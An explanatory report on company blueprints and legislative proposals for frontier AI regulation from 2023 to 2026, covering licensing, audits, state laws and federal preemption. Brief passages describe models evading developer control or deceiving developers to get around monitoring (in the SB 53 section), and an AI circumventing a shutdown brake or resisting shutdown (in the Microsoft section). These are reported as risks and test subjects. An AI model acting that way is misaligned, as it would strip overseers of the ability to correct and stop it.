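# What frontier AI developers have asked governments to require: company blueprints and legislative proposals, 2023 to 2026

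## What company blueprints are and the law they respond to

In AI policy, a company blueprint is a document in which an AI developer sets out the laws or institutions it wants governments to adopt. Most blueprints come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Microsoft and Meta have also made proposals. Since 2023, the requests have ranged from a government permit for the most powerful models to light federal rules that would replace state law.

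Advocacy groups write blueprints too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, then proposes the group's own plan. A company's blueprint differs in that the company would be bound by the law it describes. The company knows more than most legislators about what its models can do and what testing them involves. It also has a stake in which rules its rivals must follow.

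### Four kinds of document

Companies make their requests in policy papers, replies to government consultations, and testimony, and by drafting or endorsing bills. None of these legally binds the company, but some leave it much freer to change its position than others.

A company has a lot of freedom in a policy paper because it chooses which questions to answer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes its recommendations as guiding principles and leaves the details to later talks among policymakers, industry and technical experts. For instance, its passage on accountability calls for enforceable consequences when companies break the rules, but doesn't specify a fine or an agency to collect it. OpenAI could read that passage as support for either a very strict bill or a fairly mild one.

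A company's reply to a government consultation puts its position on record, but only for that moment and usually with that administration's priorities in mind. When the White House invited comments on its planned AI policy in March 2025, OpenAI proposed liability protections for companies that voluntarily let a federal institute review their models, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Fifteen months later, OpenAI's blueprint called for mandatory testing and opposed "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility.

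When an executive testifies, legislators can press on points that a paper would skip, as senators did with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May 2023. Lying to Congress is a crime, so witnesses are accountable for the truth of their factual statements, but their opinions about what Congress should do are not promises, even under oath.

Bill text is the most exacting of the four because it has definitions, deadlines and penalties, and anyone can check what it would make the company do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed four California bills by number and acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before. An endorsement can still come late or with reservations. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision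 whether to sign them. For SB 813, a bill on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, Lehane added that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement.

Most of the main documents from 2023 to late 2026 are policy papers, and five of the eight entries below date from a single summer. They include one by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

| Date | Author | Document | Kind |
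|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft | *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* | Policy paper |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Submissions to the White House on its AI Action Plan | Consultation replies |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* | Policy paper |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI | *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* | Policy paper |
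| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Framework for federal legislation | Policy paper |
| 25 June 2026 | Google | Proposal for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) | Policy paper |
| 14 July 2026 | Demis Hassabis | Paper on AI governance | Policy paper |
| 9 September 2026 | Lehane, for OpenAI | *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* | Policy paper with bill endorsements |

### The tools the proposals choose among

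The proposals combine seven regulatory tools, all of them older than AI.

- A licence is a permit that a company must hold before it acts: a drug maker needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine in the United States.
- Disclosure duties make a company publish information, as when a firm listed on a stock exchange reports its finances and business risks every year.
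- In an audit, an outsider checks the company's records or conduct, which is what accountants do with a listed firm's annual accounts.
- Government testing means that officials examine the product themselves, much as the US road safety agency crashes new cars and publishes star ratings.
- Liability rules settle who pays after something goes wrong, so that the maker of a defective ladder compensates the person who fell from it.
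- A safe harbor shields a company from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions: US copyright law protects a video site from damages over its users' uploads if, among other things, the site promptly removes infringing ones on notice.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it is the reason why no US state may set airline fares.

The same policy tool can be strong or weak depending on what it checks and what happens as a result. A government can test a model without having the power to block its release, just as a poor safety rating does not by itself take a car off the market. An auditor can check whether a product is safe, or only whether the company followed its own stated process (a procedural audit).

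Bills often combine several tools. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which a state senator introduced in February, ties a safe harbor to disclosure. A developer would not be liable for critical harms from its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill would also treat a developer as meeting those conditions if it agreed to be bound by European Union safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. This last provision is an example of compliance by agreement, in which a commitment under one authority counts as compliance with another authority's law.

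### The three state laws

The blueprints of 2026 start from laws that three states had passed or were about to pass: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI wants Congress to build on them, an approach it calls reverse federalism. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three laws share a template, and many of their definitions match word for word. This section describes California's law first, then what the other two changed.

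SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which the statute (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

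The law places its heaviest duties on large developers, which it defines by revenue and the computing power they use in training. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, a company must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. Each new model needs a transparency report, which for a large developer includes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A system card, which developers already tend to publish with a model, can serve as the report. About every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

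California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

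The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's blueprint would have companies report unauthorised access to sensitive weights even if nobody is hurt.

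Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework, and the law does not set a level of safety that the framework must meet. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the law does not let the state stop a release. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that it would keep developers from quietly abandoning safety practices as models improve or competition grows. A company may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and a separate safety policy that remains voluntary.

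People disagree about whether this is enough. ARI calls the state laws necessary steps but objects that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks, and it wants the federal government to set minimum standards for those frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is stronger against detailed technical mandates than against outside review, because a rule can let someone other than the developer judge the result without prescribing technical methods.

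New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and she signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul had complained that the original put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", and the rewrite aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

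The New York State Senate's official text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the act, can write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements. Large developers share the cost of that office. They must also file a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement works as a registration rather than a licence because the act attaches no safety test to the filing.

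Illinois went furthest when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. California's SB 53 lost a requirement for audits from 2030 when its authors narrowed the bill to meet opposition, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's negotiators removed a similar clause, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

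Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer had substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit is procedural, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

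In December 2026, then, only California's law is in force.

### The federal side

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the US government's institute for testing AI models and is part of the Department of Commerce. Developers have worked with it to test models before release. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it clear legal authority.

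As of September 2026, Congress had still not enacted a federal framework (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). A White House executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Two draft bills in Congress would displace state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

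Even without preemption, compliance with federal rules could satisfy some state requirements. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The Illinois Senate's text would let a federal regime substitute for the whole act, but only if that regime also requires comparable independent audits. If federal law did not require such audits, developers would still have to meet the Illinois requirement unless Congress preempted it.

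## Licences and a new federal agency: the proposals of 2023

In 2023, before any of the three state laws existed, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a new federal agency to license the most powerful AI models. A developer would have needed the government's permission before releasing such a model, and perhaps before training it. This is much stricter than California's SB 53, which lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes a safety framework and follows it.

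Under most safety laws, a company can put its product on sale, and the government must then find and prove any violation. Licensing requires the company to satisfy the government before it sells anything, so even a slow or undecided official keeps the product off the market. This appeals to people who fear harms that no fine could undo, but it is also much of what worries critics.

### Altman's testimony and OpenAI's inspectorate

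Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He proposed a US or global agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* describes licensing and testing requirements that would apply before a company released a model. Altman also called for safety standards and audits, Quartz reported.

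Senators who supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing included the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported this praise but said the licensing proposal "isn't ready for prime time".

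Six days later, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which used "superintelligence" to mean future AI far more capable than people. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects.

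OpenAI modelled its proposed authority on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The authority would have a say over deployment, a power the IAEA lacks, since it does not decide which reactors may run. OpenAI's post also suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Such a limit would go beyond a licence because it could slow down a company whose models had passed every test.

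OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that such an agency might one day impose, and that individual countries could follow, with the binding parts coming later. In the post, it also proposed exempting companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. It judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies, which suggests that ChatGPT at the time would have fallen outside the regime.

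In June OpenAI sent its *Comment on NTIA AI accountability policy* to the Commerce Department, which was consulting on how to hold AI developers to account. According to Search Engine Journal, the comment suggested that registration and licensing might be necessary for future foundation models that carried significant risks. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) OpenAI's licensing requests always concerned later, more powerful models.

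### Microsoft's licensing scheme

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) came out on 25 May and went into much more detail. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, then its leading model. In the blueprint, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licences and supported a new regulator to issue them. It also divided AI technology into three layers and proposed different rules for each.

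| Layer | Example | Microsoft's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, or a bank's lending software | Existing law, with no new licence |
| Models | GPT-4 | A licence to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model |
| Infrastructure | The Iowa data centre where OpenAI developed GPT-4 | A licence for the operator of the data centre |

Most businesses that use AI would never deal with the new agency. Microsoft argued that a bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to decide. Existing regulators would need more staff who understand the technology, but in many areas they would not need new laws.

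The government would first have to decide which models needed a licence. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because officials can measure it. It expected this threshold to become outdated quickly as developers learned to get more from the same computing power, so it wanted to move "in short order" to one based on what a model can do.

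A developer above the threshold would notify the agency before a large training run. The developer would assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, have its own staff and outside experts test it extensively before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way. The conditions on deployment would depend on the remaining risk and how well users and regulators could manage it. The developer would keep monitoring the model after release. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, summed up the plan as "AI will require a license" at its launch in Washington, GeekWire reported.

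Microsoft's blueprint does not set the level of risk at which the agency should refuse a licence, a time limit for its decision, or the penalty for going ahead without a licence, and leaves these for later discussion. Depending on how they are settled, the scheme could be a formality or close to a ban.

### Data centres and safety brakes

Microsoft proposed licensing data centres as a way to enforce licences for models. It noted in its blueprint that someone can easily move a trained model across a border, because the model is a file. Data centres full of specialised chips are far harder to hide, so Microsoft wanted developers of powerful models to use only licensed ones. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly show that it complied with export controls.

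The operator would then have a continuing duty to help protect models from attack and to share information about threats with the developer and the regulator. For sensitive uses, it would also have to check who its customers were, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. It might also report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run, so the regulator could check whether that customer had a licence.

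Microsoft would have needed these licences itself and was well placed to get them. A rule requiring every developer of powerful models to use an approved data centre brings business to companies that already run one. Microsoft answered that developers could choose among several suppliers, or build their own facilities if they met the same standards.

The blueprint had a separate plan for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. It compared the plan to the lift. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own lift in front of a crowd, and a safety brake caught the car. Microsoft wanted the law to require something similar in AI, in four steps:

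1. The government would define which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested systems that affect large networks, deal with the physical world, run at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm. An office assistant at a power company would not count.
2. Developers would build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
3. Operators would test the system regularly and show that people could stay in control of it.
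4. The system would run only in a licensed data centre, which would give people a second place to stop it if the first brake failed.

Microsoft anticipated the worry that an AI system more capable than people might find a way around the brake. It replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them unable to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. These results were reassuring about the models of early 2023 but didn't cover their successors, and Microsoft acknowledged that the testing would have to continue.

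Smith took the plan to Congress on 12 September 2023. By then Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed a framework under which an independent oversight body would license and audit AI developers. Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*. He said most AI models did a single job and needed no new law, but the most capable ones posed risks too great to leave to self-regulation. He also agreed with the senators that Congress should replace Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI.

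The testimony was a little more cautious than the blueprint. In May Microsoft said it "envisioned" duties such as advance notice of training runs, while in September Smith wrote that a licensing regime "may require" them. He also urged Congress to consider carefully the effect on open-source models. He was more ambitious about foreign recognition, hoping that a system one country had judged safe could qualify as safe in another, as an aircraft can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

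### The case for permission before training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the reasoning behind licences more fully than either company had. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note on the first page, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse everything in the paper, so it is not a company proposal, although OpenAI published it on its website.

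Anderljung and colleagues described three ways governments could get developers to follow safety standards: encourage voluntary certification, give a regulator the power to fine companies, or require a licence. Voluntary certification would probably not be enough for the most powerful models. Fines can deter violations but are imposed only afterwards, while a licence lets the government act before anyone gets hurt.

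A licence to deploy a model would resemble drug approval, but the paper suggested that governments might need to license development too. Someone might steal a dangerous model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and test them on small groups long before launch, and some models may never go on sale. The United States already regulates some other risky activities before a product reaches the market. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

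The paper was careful about when any of this would be justified. Licences made sense only for the riskiest AI, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. For the models of 2023, they could have been an excessive burden. The authors also gave a frank list of costs:

- Compliance could take money and time away from research, including research on safety.
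- Early rules could lock in ideas that soon turned out to be wrong.
- Regulators who depended on companies for expertise could end up serving those companies, a problem known as regulatory capture.
- A government could abuse its control over AI for narrow political ends.
- Developers could move to countries with looser rules. The paper's suggested remedy was to regulate which models people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based.

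A more immediate difficulty was that an agency cannot sensibly grant or refuse a licence without a reliable test of whether a model is safe. Anderljung and colleagues said the tests of 2023 were at an early stage, and wanted governments to invest in standards and expert staff first. Anthropic, which didn't ask for licences, took a similar view on this point.

### The alternatives from Google and Anthropic

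Google and Anthropic answered the same Commerce Department consultation as OpenAI. Google opposed a new "Department of AI". It preferred what it called a hub-and-spoke approach, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, would advise the agencies that already regulate each industry. In the filing, quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), Google argued that AI raises different issues in banking, health care and other regulated fields, and that the existing regulators know those fields.

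Microsoft partly agreed. Its blueprint quoted an earlier Google paper with approval on this point, because Microsoft also wanted existing regulators to handle applications. The two companies disagreed about the underlying models. A banking regulator can judge whether lending software is fair, but it has no particular reason to ask whether the model inside that software could also help someone build a weapon. This was the weakest part of Google's plan, since the risks that worried OpenAI and Microsoft were not confined to any one industry. Another problem, as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out, is that NIST lacks the authority to enforce rules. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, suggested giving the job to the Federal Trade Commission, which has that authority.

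Some opponents of a new agency objected to any approval process. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’* that would-be regulators dwell on worst cases and treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". A licence does put the burden of proof on the developer, but whether that is a fair criticism depends on how bad and how likely the worst case is.

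Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) concentrates on testing. It recommends neither a licence nor a new agency, but some of its recommendations are strict. Developers would register large training runs with their government beforehand, in a confidential registry, and give details of the model, the computers and the safety plans. They would have to disclose how they tested their models and what they found. Before each advanced model's release, outsiders would have to attack it to look for weaknesses, which is called red teaming.

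Anthropic wanted the government to fund better tests and use them to set a risk threshold. A developer could release a model below the threshold once someone had verified that it met existing standards. If a model was above the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would halt until suitable safeguards were in place, and regulators would review the model. Anthropic did not say who would order the halt. If it was the government, the proposal would come close to requiring a licence, but only for the riskiest models.

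Anthropic called the tests available at the time "an incomplete patchwork" and said that most people skilled in red teaming worked inside private AI companies, so it wanted good outside testing to exist before the law made it a condition of release. OpenAI and Microsoft could have accepted this order too, but Anthropic made it central. The order makes sense, because an agency without good tests would either approve models without properly checking them or delay them for no clear reason.

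### Whether licences protect incumbents

The most common suspicion about the 2023 proposals was that large companies wanted licences to keep out competitors. GeekWire noted in its report on Microsoft's launch that the company had almost 350 people working on AI governance and that few rivals could match this. Much of the work of getting a licence is the same for a company of fifty people as for one of 200,000, so it is a greater burden on the smaller company. Delays also hurt start-ups more because they may run out of money while waiting.

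A licence that required developers to monitor how people use a model and check who they are might make it impossible to publish a powerful model openly. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer do either, however much it spends.

The companies would also have helped to write the rules. Microsoft offered to share its expertise so that governments could decide which models needed a licence. In a post from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that employed a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the writer said that companies had useful knowledge but "a clear conflict of interest" in setting the terms. The writer still thought that some form of licensing would probably be necessary. These views are compatible, because a rule can be good even if a company asks for it for selfish reasons, but can still go wrong if the company drafts the details.

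Supporters of licences mostly replied by proposing exemptions. OpenAI wanted to exempt everything below its capability threshold from licences and audits, and Microsoft wanted to cover only a small number of very advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold based on training compute, and noted that it would be fair because a company that can afford enough compute to cross it can probably afford the cost of complying.

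These exemptions protect small companies that build small models. They do much less for a new company that wants to compete with OpenAI's most capable models, the kind of competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear. Compute thresholds also become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The paper suggested gradually lowering the threshold in response, but that would gradually cover companies with less money.

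Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that governments could subsidise smaller companies' compliance costs and step in if licensed companies abused their market power. Neither OpenAI's post nor Microsoft's blueprint included help for newcomers with the cost of a licence. The objection that licences favour incumbents is therefore a good reason to doubt the companies' versions of the scheme, but a weaker reason to reject licences altogether. Drug approval also favours large companies, and governments keep it because they think untested drugs would be worse.

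### When the requests stopped

OpenAI stopped asking for licences sometime between June 2023, when it suggested future models might need them, and March 2025, when it asked the White House for voluntary reviews instead. Its June 2026 blueprint proposed testing without a government veto over release, so it did not return to licences. Smith's testimony of September 2023 appears to be the last major document in which Microsoft asked for licences.

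The companies have said little to explain what happened to the federal licence. Microsoft had described its 2023 proposals as early ideas that needed more work, so it never promised to stand by the details. Lehane acknowledged in September 2026 that OpenAI had changed its position, but that change concerned California's bills.

Any account of the motives is therefore an inference. The companies may have been responding to politics, since the March 2025 submissions went to an administration that wanted lighter rules, and a request for a new licensing agency would have had little chance. They may also have come to see how burdensome a licence could be, or decided that testing could achieve most of the same safety with less delay. It seems less likely that the risks turned out smaller than expected. OpenAI wanted licences for models more powerful than those of 2023, and developers have since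 built such models, so by its original reasoning the case for a licence should have grown stronger. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It left licences out of its 2023 recommendations, but in 2026 it asked for a government power to block dangerous models.

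## Light federal rules in place of state law: the submissions of 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI and Google replied that federal law should override state rules on frontier models and that federal testing should stay voluntary, and neither asked for a licensing requirement. Anthropic agreed with them about building power plants and buying AI for government offices, but it raised the prospect of mandatory testing and said nothing about state law.

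The companies answered the same question within ten days of each other, so their replies are easier to compare than policy papers from different years. The question leaned toward lighter regulation, and a company that wanted new rules had to persuade officials who were looking for rules to avoid. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the web page where a federal research office published the replies, the government wanted ideas for sustaining American "AI dominance" and for keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that his officials had made beating China a major priority.

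### Who replied

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published their responses in March, and Meta gave its text to the newsletter Platformer. The government released the full set of 10,068 responses on 24 April. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* then summarised several more, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's company xAI does not appear in the press roundups, but these covered only a few dozen responses, so it may also have submitted one.

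Some developers also contributed jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. The Forum submitted its *FMF Response* (2025) on 14 March, a day after OpenAI and Google submitted their own responses.

### The argument for light rules

Competition with China was the main argument. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anyone could download. Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's submission, judged R1 at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that AI policy had paid too much attention to risks and often ignored the harm misguided regulation does.

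OpenAI argued that every new state requirement would slow American developers and barely affect their Chinese rivals, because a state can enforce its rules much more easily against a company in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year. If even a few dozen passed, a developer would have to satisfy different definitions and deadlines for the same model. Google warned of a "chaotic patchwork" and argued that frontier models are a federal matter because they bear on national security.

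Google also thought existing law already covered much of what needed regulating. An autocorrect feature and a medical tool in an emergency room pose very different risks, so it wanted regulators to build on each industry's rules and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". Technical standards could fill some of the gaps, and experts can update them faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Some companies that mainly use AI rather than develop it agreed. JPMorgan Chase considered current banking rules well suited to AI, PYMNTS reported, and Uber pointed to existing law on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection.

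This is a good case against fifty separate regimes for frontier models, but a weaker one against a federal regime, because a strict national law would end the patchwork as well as a light one would. The figure of 781 counts AI bills of every kind, while the relief OpenAI spelled out concerned state rules on the security of frontier models. Its one example of such a rule, California's SB 1047, never became law because the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

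Relying on existing law leaves the same gap as Google's 2023 plan, because no industry regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon. Google partly conceded this by asking the government to identify which capabilities of the most advanced models could threaten national security and to develop safeguards with industry.

The China argument is also very flexible. OpenAI used R1 to argue for training on copyrighted work, Meta used it to argue for open models, and Anthropic used it to argue for government testing. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for these policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek. (The newsletter's writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

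### OpenAI's bargain and Google's alternative

OpenAI proposed a trade in which companies would work with the government on what Lehane called "a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and would give companies a single point of contact. Federal agencies would test models at their own secure sites, compare American models with foreign ones, and check foreign models for back doors.

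In return, participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, and an easier path to government contracts. They would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Because preemption was a benefit of taking part, a company that stayed out might still have to follow state law.

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that most of the top developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under President Biden. The government would have given up a lot for something it mostly had. OpenAI did not propose requiring companies to fix dangers that the tests uncovered. The scheme would have been voluntary for companies but binding on states. In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that displacing state law would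 take an act of Congress.

Google wanted preemption for frontier models whether or not a developer took part in testing. It asked the Commerce Department and its standards body, NIST, to create voluntary evaluations for major risks. It also wanted other countries to accept the results through "home government" testing, in which an American developer would work with American officials on a narrow set of assessments and foreign governments would not run their own.

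Google supported model cards and technical reports, in which developers describe their models, and called them an industry norm. It opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. This position is compatible with a narrow disclosure law, but Google did not ask for one.

### OpenAI's January blueprint

OpenAI published its *Economic Blueprint* in January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI (2025) presented its March proposals as building on that document. Lehane said that all of them came from the blueprint except those on copyright, which updated it. This supports Platformer's complaint, because if OpenAI had most of its requests ready before R1 appeared, R1 can't be the reason for them, though it may have made them more urgent.

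OpenAI's March submission restates three principles from its blueprint. The company wanted free and fair competition and wanted to prevent governments from using AI to control their citizens or threaten other countries. It also wanted developers and users to be free to work as they see fit, "in exchange for following clear, common-sense technical standards" and being held accountable when they don't.

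That last principle puts obligations on both sides and would fit a strict law, but the detailed proposals OpenAI made in March for carrying it out were almost entirely voluntary. They included the freedom but very little of the accountability. The government would coordinate technical standards for frontier models, but OpenAI did not propose making them mandatory, and it named no penalty or agency to impose one.

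### How to compare the texts

Researchers compare large sets of documents by content analysis, which means sorting text into categories and counting the results. They first choose a unit, such as a sentence, a request or a whole submission. Then they write a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. At least two people apply the codebook separately to the same sample. If they often disagree, the categories are too vague and the researchers revise them.

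Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 requests and would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance.

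Counting words is quicker than reading the proposals but much less reliable. Platformer counted the word "safety" once in OpenAI's submission and once in Google's, but OpenAI used it three times, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic used the word only in the names of government institutes and the title of a report it cited, yet it asked for more safety testing than OpenAI or Google. It preferred to write about national security, probably because its readers also preferred that subject.

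### What larger studies found

*AI in every home*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, covers the comments on the Action Plan. It focuses on about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations, and sets aside those of more than 9,000 individuals, nearly all of whom worried about copyright. The organisations often asked for AI education, more energy infrastructure, and cooperation between government and industry. Some wanted the government to focus on innovation, while others wanted stronger federal guardrails. Many supported risk-based rules.

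The IAPP did not publish a codebook, a measure of agreement between coders, or a count for each theme, so its findings show what people wrote about more reliably than how many held each view.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is more rigorous but has a different subject, the evidence that commenters cite. It covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations and proposed rules related to AI, selected from 13,698 by removing very short comments, mass campaigns and other unsuitable files. In a first test, four people marked the citations in six comments. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 on where each citation was and 1.00 on what kind it was. A language model then extracted citations from the whole set, with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.86 against human annotations (a score of 1 means no errors or omissions).

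Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators just by flooding them with technical material in public comments. They did not rule out that companies have influence in other ways, such as through private meetings or research funding.

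Comments on US regulation in general show a similar difference in interests. *DOCKET* (2026) found that 63% of industry's comments focused on economic matters, while labour unions focused most on safety, at 39%. The emphasis on growth and competitiveness in the Action Plan submissions therefore looks fairly ordinary for businesses.

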